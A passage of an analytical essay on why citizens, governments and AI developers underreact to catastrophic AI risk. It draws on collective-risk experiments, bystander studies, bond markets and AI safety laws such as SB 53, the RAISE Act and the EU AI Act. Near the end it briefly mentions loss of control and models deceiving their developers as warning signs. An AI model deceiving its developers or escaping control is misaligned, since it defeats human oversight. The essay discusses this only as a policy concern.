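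The paradox arises because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In figures that Rose used, mothers under 30 had a 0.7-in-1,000 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, compared with at least 13 in 1,000 for mothers of 40 and over. But the younger mothers had 78% of the babies, so they accounted for 51% of the cases, while the oldest group accounted for 13%. A programme limited to mothers of 40 and over would have missed most of the cases.

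Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes how a policy can be very good for a population but only marginally useful to any individual. It treats this partly as an ethical conflict between protecting the most vulnerable and doing as much good as possible. Extinction doesn't raise that conflict, since everyone is equally vulnerable, but individuals still have little motive to act on a policy that benefits each of them only slightly.

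Suppose a citizen can lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion by spending an evening and $50 on a campaign for AI safety rules. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth one cent to the citizen and, as in the earlier calculation, about $3.3 million to the 330 million people in the United States. The $50 is 5,000 times the citizen's own benefit but only 1/66,000 of the country's. Under the cost-loss rule, this citizen and every other citizen should stay at home.

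This explains less than it seems to, because even a little altruism would reverse the answer. A citizen who values a stranger's life at one-thousandth of their own would value the benefit at about $3,300. People vote and give blood for similar reasons. Those who stay at home probably doubt that giving up the evening would lower the risk at all, or haven't thought about it.

A government is supposed to add up the benefits that single citizens ignore, and can require everyone to contribute. But Rose warned that when each person gains little from a mass precaution, a small harm to each can outweigh the gain. In one trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, though only about 1 patient in 1,000 a year had a fatal complication. Rose concluded that anyone introducing a new protective measure, such as a drug, must produce evidence that it is safe,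 while removing an unnatural exposure, such as smoke, deserves some presumption of safety. In the dispute over AI, supporters of a halt can use this distinction to describe AI as an unnatural exposure, and opponents can use it to describe the halt as an untested treatment for the whole economy.

### Experiments with a shared target

Nations and companies are in the citizen's position too, but there are fewer of them and each one's choice matters more. Economists and psychologists have studied this situation in laboratory games where a group loses money unless its members together pay enough to prevent the loss.

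Many of these studies are modelled on *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six for ten rounds, and each started with €40. In each round, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, or €20 per player, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, everyone faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, and players knew which from the start. Of the ten groups that played at each probability, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

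The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay, so their choice doesn't show that they ignored the risk. If a group reached the target, a player who had paid a fair share was sure to keep €20. If the group paid nothing, each player had a 90% chance of keeping €40, or €36 on average. At a 50% risk, both choices were worth €20 on average, so the target was worth reaching only if the risk was higher. The groups facing a 90% risk did show a failure to cooperate. Half of them missed the target, most by a small amount, although reaching it would have left everyone far better off.

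Many precautions against AI catastrophe cost a far smaller share of the potential loss than €20 is of €40. The $330 billion measure in the earlier example is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%, so a country that accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate is much more like the players who faced a 90% risk than those who faced a 10% risk.

Milinski and colleagues' players knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. In the basic version, each member lost a further €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In other versions, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, or the number of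 chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, or both. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
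| Number of chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation was ruined when players didn't know how many chips were needed to avoid catastrophe, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the number needed, catastrophe was certain, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%. These groups proposed and pledged more than the others but bought about half as much. Of the players who knew the size of the loss but not the number needed, 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, as did 75% of those who knew neither.

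If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 135, the tenth can save €15 by spending €6 on the last 15. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 the chip pays anyway, but the chip costs €1. Because the chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, each player wants someone else to buy it, which is the same problem the citizen faces.

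It follows that a narrower range should restore cooperation. If the number needed is between 145 and 155, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. The range at which buying stops paying is €15 / (€1 – €0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried ranges on both sides of that line. (The first and last rows seem to be the groups from the 2012 experiment.)

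| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 made catastrophe happen every time.

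In real life, information about a danger may arrive late, after people have got used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore tested late warnings. Their 240 participants played a version of Milinski and colleagues' game. For some groups the target was a known $120, and for the rest it was an unknown amount between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the groups with an unknown target learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target from the start raised $120. Among the groups that didn't, three of ten raised that amount with no warning, four of ten with the vague warning and seven of ten with the precise one.

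The precise warning raised contributions in the second half by more than chance could explain. The number of successful groups rose from three to seven, but with so few groups that could be luck. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them safe for certain, although that was only $22 each. The groups with no warning raised $101 on average, close to the total of about $107 that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated was best for a group that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Raising more would have cost more than it was worth. Some of what looks like selfishness under uncertainty may therefore be a sensible refusal to pay a very high price for safety.

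### What carries over to AI developers

In AI, the closest equivalent to the unknown number of chips is the level of ability at which people would lose control of a system. Developers don't know where that level is, or whether it exists. If the experiments are a guide, research showing that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people instead of 1 billion will do little to make developers hold back. Research on which abilities are dangerous could do more, but only if it narrows the range a great deal. The games also give a reason to discount developers' statements of intent. The students who were least sure where the danger lay promised the most and kept the fewest promises. Unlike developers, they had no shareholders and met the other players only for an afternoon.

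But whether cooperation collapses in the games depends on the stakes. If the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were €150 instead of €15, players would gain by buying chips for any range up to about 158 chips wide, and cooperation could survive even the range from 100 to 200. The head of an AI company who believed that crossing the line meant death for everyone, including their own children, would have far more at stake than a player who risks €15. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that treaties can easily hold countries back from a known threshold if avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, and that an unknown threshold "typically" ends cooperation. "Typically" allows for exceptions, which may matter when the loss is extinction. But a developer who thinks the probability is tiny, or expects others to cross the line anyway, has much less to lose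 by carrying on.

The students also agreed about the facts. The experimenters told them the rules and a computer spun a wheel in front of them, so nobody could dispute that the threshold was real. AI developers, by contrast, don't agree even on a range of probabilities. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments comparing groups that know the odds of each possible threshold with groups that know nothing about it. Some find that knowing the odds helps, and others find no difference.

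Contributions in the games add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. AI safety may depend instead on the least careful developer. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, the care that nine others take won't prevent it, and each of the nine has even less reason to be careful. The games also leave out the rewards for getting ahead that AI companies compete for.

Some differences are more hopeful. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each has more influence on the outcome than a citizen has, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Communication helped in several of the games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a six-player game in which three players started out rich and three poor, and groups succeeded much more often when the rich could pledge to make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*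 reports that messages about how players felt and what they expected kept cooperative players contributing after their group had fallen behind, though committed free riders did not respond to them.

Barrett and Dannenberg propose changing what each player gains by cooperating, instead of relying on fear of the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made joining worthwhile as long as most others joined. For AI, members of an agreement might refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders or to buy their AI services. Such a penalty would give even a government that thinks the risk is zero a reason to join.

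A population also can't learn from its own extinction and try again, as groups in experiments can after they fail. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski and colleagues' study, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could improve by playing again. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had five practice rounds before the one that counted.

### Smoke under the door

People in a group also judge how serious a danger is by watching one another. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three unsuspecting students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups.

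In another version, two of the three people were actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten students reported it. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, according to the passage quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

The essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the two usual explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will make the effort. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry, sees only calm faces and concludes there is nothing to worry about.

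The smoke experiment was small, with only eight groups and ten individuals, and people often behave better in public emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of real fights in several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and most often when the crowd was largest. The results may not conflict, because a fight is easy to recognize, while smoke could be steam. If ambiguity makes people wait for each other, a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years is more like the smoke than a fight.

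In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) applies the experiment to AI. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He infers that people who ignore smoke are more afraid of embarrassment than of wasting time. In his view, people who propose to start work on AI safety when the danger is closer are waiting for an alarm that will never ring. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers saw an alien ship thirty years away, nobody would wait thirty years to think about it. He adds that anyone with a real plan to wait could produce a timetable of what to do and when.

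One reader of the essay objected that people respond to fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, which suggests that people could practise responding to a warning about AI too. Another wrote that he feels just as awkward when an alarm goes off, and normally ignores it. A third pointed out that fire alarms exist because fires are common, and that nobody has installed an alarm for alien invasions.

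Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agrees that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that fear of embarrassment is the whole reason. She also doubts that people usually need an alarm. In her account, concern about a danger grows gradually. Evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early and put up with looking silly, others find it easier to join them, and the argument spreads. It is then not very important whether a single event ever settles the matter for everybody.

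Events since 2017 fit Grace's account better, at least for what people are willing to say. After the experts' statement of 2023 and the staff letter of July 2026, it seems unlikely that worried researchers keep quiet because they think no one else is worried. That weakens pluralistic ignorance as an explanation for inaction in 2026. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to dismiss, because in both texts the experts and staff mostly ask others to act.

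The companies' outward calm may still mislead outsiders. A developer may be worried and keep releasing new models because its competitors do. Its conduct is then poor evidence of what it believes, like the shrug of a student who has privately noticed the smoke. But a legislator who sees the releases may infer that the people who know most aren't worried.

### What interest rates reveal about belief

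How people invest is sometimes better evidence of what they believe than their facial expressions or the statements they sign. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. Long-term real rates were low, so either investors did not expect such AI for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

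Their reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases people save less and try to borrow more, and interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. In the standard formula,

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, r would be 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. No such record exists for δ, since no market has ever traded through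 a known and large risk of extinction.

Explosive growth or near-certain doom would be obvious in the bond market, but Hubinger's estimate would be easy to miss. A 70% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, adds 12 percentage points a year to the real interest rate over the decade. A 10% chance adds only about one point, or about a third of a point on a thirty-year bond if the danger ends after the first ten years. Economists can't explain real rates to within a third of a point, so low rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect doom but almost no evidence about whether they believe there is a 10% chance of it.

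More recent data don't settle the question. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. That rise is bigger than a 10% risk would produce, but heavy government borrowing could also have caused it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction or vast abundance less likely. But there were few releases to study, and bond prices move for many other reasons.

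Interest rates can understate how much investors believe in catastrophic AI risk. An investor who is sure of doom can't collect on a bet that pays out afterwards. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that the investor can borrow and spend now, or bet that rates will rise before the end as other investors come to agree. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and a bet on others changing their minds can lose money for years. Fear of AI can also push rates down. Someone who expects AI to take their job but leave them alive should save more, and someone who expects the future to belong to the owners of capital should buy shares today.

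Markets can also be slow to react. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, the day before the superforecasters gave their 3% forecast on the coronavirus. Investors watch prices for clues to what others know, much as the students in the smoky room watched faces. If every fund manager takes low rates to mean that better-informed people are calm, rates can stay low even if nobody has looked into the risk.

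The same arithmetic applies to individuals. Critics sometimes ask why people who fear AI still pay into a pension. Someone who divides a fixed sum between the next ten years and the years after, cares equally about both periods, and values each doubling of spending the same would save 50% if there were no risk of extinction. They would save 47% with a 10% risk of not reaching the later period, and 23% with a 70% risk. A researcher can therefore sincerely put the risk at 10% and keep paying into a pension, but one who puts it at 70% and saves as much as everyone else would need another reason for doing so.

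## How governments treat present harms and uncertain catastrophes

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all legislated against catastrophic risks from AI, although no AI catastrophe has happened. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, its law on these risks, in September 2025. A year earlier he had signed laws against sexual deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill against AI catastrophes, as one would expect if governments act on harms they can see and discount uncertain future ones. Laws on present harms and on catastrophes differ mostly in how much they require.

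### What the laws require

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The House of Representatives passed the act by 409 votes to 2. In 2026 the EU banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December.

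State laws on catastrophic AI risk apply to developers according to their size. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's RAISE Act has the same size thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting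 (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Highest penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | An intimate image published without consent | Do not publish; platforms remove within 48 hours of a request | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms | May 2025; for platforms, May 2026 |
| EU bans | AI-generated intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | Do not offer or use AI for this | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | December 2026 |
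| SB 53 (California) | Size of model and company | Publish a safety plan; report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Size of model and company | Publish a safety plan; report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

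None of these laws is based on a stated probability of extinction. New York's law repeats California's phrase "foreseeable and material", and neither law attaches a number to it. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, but doesn't set a probability above which a risk is unacceptable. Computing power and revenue determine who must comply, so the duties would be the same even if every expert's estimate fell from 10% to 0.1%. Some legislators may still have voted for these laws because an estimate worried them.

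The Take It Down Act prohibits certain conduct, whereas the state laws mostly require companies to describe what they are doing. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The highest fine for one violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find as well as report them.

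### Governments have retreated on present harms too

The Take It Down Act places very little burden on AI developers, since its duties fall on people who post images and platforms that host them. Rules on present harms that would burden developers, or businesses that use AI, have been less successful. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives several examples. The European Commission withdrew a directive on liability for harm from AI. Colorado's governor, who had signed a major AI law in 2024, came to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The Trump administration recommended deleting references to misinformation from the Commerce Department's guide to AI risks.

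In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute announced that it would not focus on bias, which is a present harm, but it kept working on possible catastrophes. Governments therefore do not always give present harms priority over future ones.

The timing of the harm explains France's position on the EU's AI Act even less well. France had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. No survey had shown experts becoming less worried in the meantime. But the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral."

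The G7 countries changed course in a similar way. In 2023 they agreed on a code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the wider shift among democracies mainly to the Trump administration's influence, but also to international competition, lobbying and growing evidence that AI was profitable. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, though the 2024 results were not yet public.

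The cost of a rule to the industry therefore predicts how governments act at least as well as whether the harm is present or future. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are an exception, since they passed despite opposition and impose some costs on developers.

### Victims and proof of cause

Present harms still have political advantages, including victims who can speak for themselves. A classmate made fake nude pictures of a Texas teenager, and her family struggled for months to get a platform to remove them. She campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and a legislator who heard her story knew who had suffered, what had gone wrong and what a law could change. Supporters of SB 53, by contrast, could offer legislators only experts and scenarios.

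Cause is also much easier to prove for deepfakes, because the picture exists and the person in it can say that she did not consent. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the same scale of harm as SB 53's, requires that a model "materially contribute" to the deaths, injuries or damage, and it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere. If a terrorist group carried out an attack with a pathogen it had made with help from an AI model, a textbook and a stolen sample, investigators might argue for years about how much the model had contributed.

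### What voters reward

Voters could give officials a reason to prevent disasters by rewarding those who do. To test whether they do, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on disaster relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control, with county-level results of American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how many votes the president's party gained from each type of spending by looking at changes within each county and allowing for national swings.

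Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. That works out at one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness gained it nothing measurable, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. At that rate, $27,000 of preparedness would prevent roughly $400,000 of damage without winning a vote. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief over the period and $195 million on preparedness. (The $15 is an average, and the next project in line would probably save less.)

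Healy and Malhotra found more evidence that voters favour private benefits over shared ones than that they are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within a single presidential term. They also ignored relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Only direct payments to individuals won votes. If that is why voters ignore preparedness, preventing extinction would win politicians very few votes, because the benefit is shared by everyone and involves no payments to individuals.

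Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% the reverse. They also asked people to judge hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending on relief. People may be more generous in surveys than in elections, but voters also approved nine of the eleven disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022, slightly above the usual approval rate for such referendums.

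Both studies can be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a new flood wall gets little coverage. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. An official who took precautions against AI catastrophe might therefore gain more by publicising them than colleagues expect. But floods are more familiar to voters than AI catastrophe, and in the survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked the risk of extinction sixth out of eight issues.

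### Whose job it is, and for how long

A deepfake victim can go to the police, and the Federal Trade Commission already had staff who dealt with online platforms, but no agency is obviously responsible for AI catastrophe. California sends reports under SB 53 to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Either arrangement may work, but neither agency had much reason to hire AI experts before the laws passed.

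For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people about such obstacles. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies and campaign groups. Their criticism was mostly about how institutions work and hardly ever about whether the risks were real. A UN official who worked on health security said that if a crisis came tomorrow, it would be too late. Someone who wrote AI policy was not sure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be.

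Several interviewees blamed short planning periods. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding, and that governments treat emergencies as unpredictable events outside the normal budget. An international civil servant said staff at bodies such as the World Bank respond to member states' requests, the day's news and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" and thought lack of time might explain as much as political pressure does.

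Language was another obstacle. When a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness," the treasury will ask what the word means and what return the money will earn, and there is no standard answer. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders, and suggested the term "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another looked forward to being able to tell a general that he worked on existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper."

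Officials sometimes act without believing in the danger. One interviewee had persuaded an assistant to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

The interviews can show what officials complain about, but not how common each complaint is. Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and not all of them worked on catastrophes. They also held the interviews in late 2019 and 2020, before most politicians had thought much about advanced AI.

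In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the same problem from the policymaker's point of view. He imagined a senior policymaker who starts the day worrying about a war in Europe, inflation, China and seventeen groups planning attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells them that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the government acts now. Clark thinks people who bring such warnings often don't realise how crazy they sound.

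Clark's policymaker gets little in return for acting on an expert's warning. If the measures work, they avert or delay a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and few of the rest believed in. The expert who asked for them will say that they were the bare minimum and that the danger has grown since. The policymaker therefore can't tell whether the measures did any good, whereas flood engineers can at least see how high the water rose.

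### SB 1047 and the demand for evidence

SB 1047 would have required more of developers than SB 53 does. According to Moses, companies with the most powerful models would have had to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and pay for an outside audit every year. The legislature passed the bill. Twelve days before he vetoed it, Newsom publicly asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he couldn't solve for everything.

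In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which presumably meant data on what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. He also objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, when a small model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous.

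Newsom's objection about model size can't have been decisive, because SB 53 also covers only very large models and he signed it. By then, a group of experts had written the study he asked for, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and the new bill had dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. He may have waited for evidence and then acted on it, or he may have waited until the bill's requirements were light enough for the industry to accept, and the record is consistent with either explanation.

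The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act before the evidence is good may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, the danger may arrive first, especially if AI abilities jump suddenly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, adds that early rules can entrench policies that don't work.

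Asking for evidence before acting is more reasonable when the evidence can arrive before the harm. Researchers can safely test in a laboratory whether an AI model helps a novice with the steps of making a weapon, so a minister can reasonably ask to see such a test before restricting a model. But the clearest proof that people will lose control of an AI system would be an actual loss of control. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as models that deceive their developers, but a minister who insists on proof has in effect decided not to act.

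GovAI presents SB 53 as a way to resolve the dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, the government checks their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. The law's light duties are easier to defend for this reason, since collecting information does little damage if the danger turns out to be small.

The approach depends on how honest and complete the information is. Moses argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents, and wants to force companies to accept more outside evaluators. That is an advocate's judgement, but companies have an obvious motive to make their models look safe. SB 53 also doesn't say what evidence would lead to stricter rules, so legislators could collect reports for years and still disagree about whether they had seen enough.

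Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas he rejected. On 18 September 2026, in the same month as the resignations and warnings at AI companies, he told state agencies to speed up work on two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. He also asked the agencies to recommend, by 16 November, what to do about mandatory independent checks and kill switches. A new bill would normally take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

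### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue instead that frightening stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits companies that want to avoid rules on their current products. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain.

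Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with the control group.

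| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
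| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | –0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one result in the table suggests that they distracted people from present harms, a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought those harms would be. Its p-value was just above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually treat a result as evidence of more than chance, and the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, most of the other changes suggest that reading about extinction made people more worried about AI in general.

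This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about politics, where the critics mostly worry about how legislators spend their time and where governments and foundations spend their money. A committee may have time for only one hearing even if people care about both problems equally. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Hoes suitably limits her conclusion, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

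The ratings also help explain why officials hear more demand for action on present harms. People thought existential harms were less likely than present ones, which is reasonable, but they gave both about the same score for impact. Someone who thinks existential harms are less likely and equally bad will put present harms first. The scale may partly explain the similar impact scores, since a person who gives widespread bias 8 out of 10 can't give extinction a score a thousand times as high.

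### The case for putting present harms first

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial, disagrees and argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before investigating it. That seems right as an argument for investigating a risk, and the cost-loss rule gives the same result. But it doesn't settle which laws a government should pass first.

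*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the middle position taken by a House of Lords committee. The committee thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. It also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted that nobody had good early-warning indicators for them. A government could agree with the committee and still fund better indicators.

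*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also argues, on grounds of fairness, that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they attract investment into AI while overlooking people it already harms, many of them in poorer countries. Its example is political misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before chatbots. Extinction would kill Kenyans too, but people who are being harmed now have a claim on governments that doesn't depend on any estimate of future risk. A government that ignores them will also find it harder to win their support for precautions against something worse.

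Dealing with present harms can also prepare governments for larger ones. Inspectors who have examined companies' models for bias, and courts that have traced harms to AI systems, will be more useful in an emergency than those without such experience. This preparation is limited, because a regulator that removes fake images learns very little from that work about a model that escapes its developer's control.

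The strongest reason to start with present harms may be that governments can find out whether their measures work. If a government spent $10 million on a unit that pursues people who make sexual deepfakes, and the unit spared 2,000 people a year harm worth $10,000 each, the benefit would be $20 million. The same money spent on AI safety research would do as much good if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 165 million, counting only the lives of Americans now living at $10 million each. Many people who work on AI risk would expect a much larger reduction, but nobody could check whether it had happened. The government could review the deepfake unit's cases after a year and close the unit if it had failed. This gives an official who can afford only one of the two a decent reason to choose the unit, even if she takes Hubinger's estimate seriously. If the budget covers both, she needs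 another reason to leave out the research.

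## How AI companies weigh their own risk estimates

The heads of some AI companies have put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more while spending billions of dollars building the technology. An official can dismiss Hubinger's estimate as exaggerated, but these executives made their own estimates. Most of their reasons for carrying on are about how much one company can change the risk, not how large the risk is.

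### What the leaders have said

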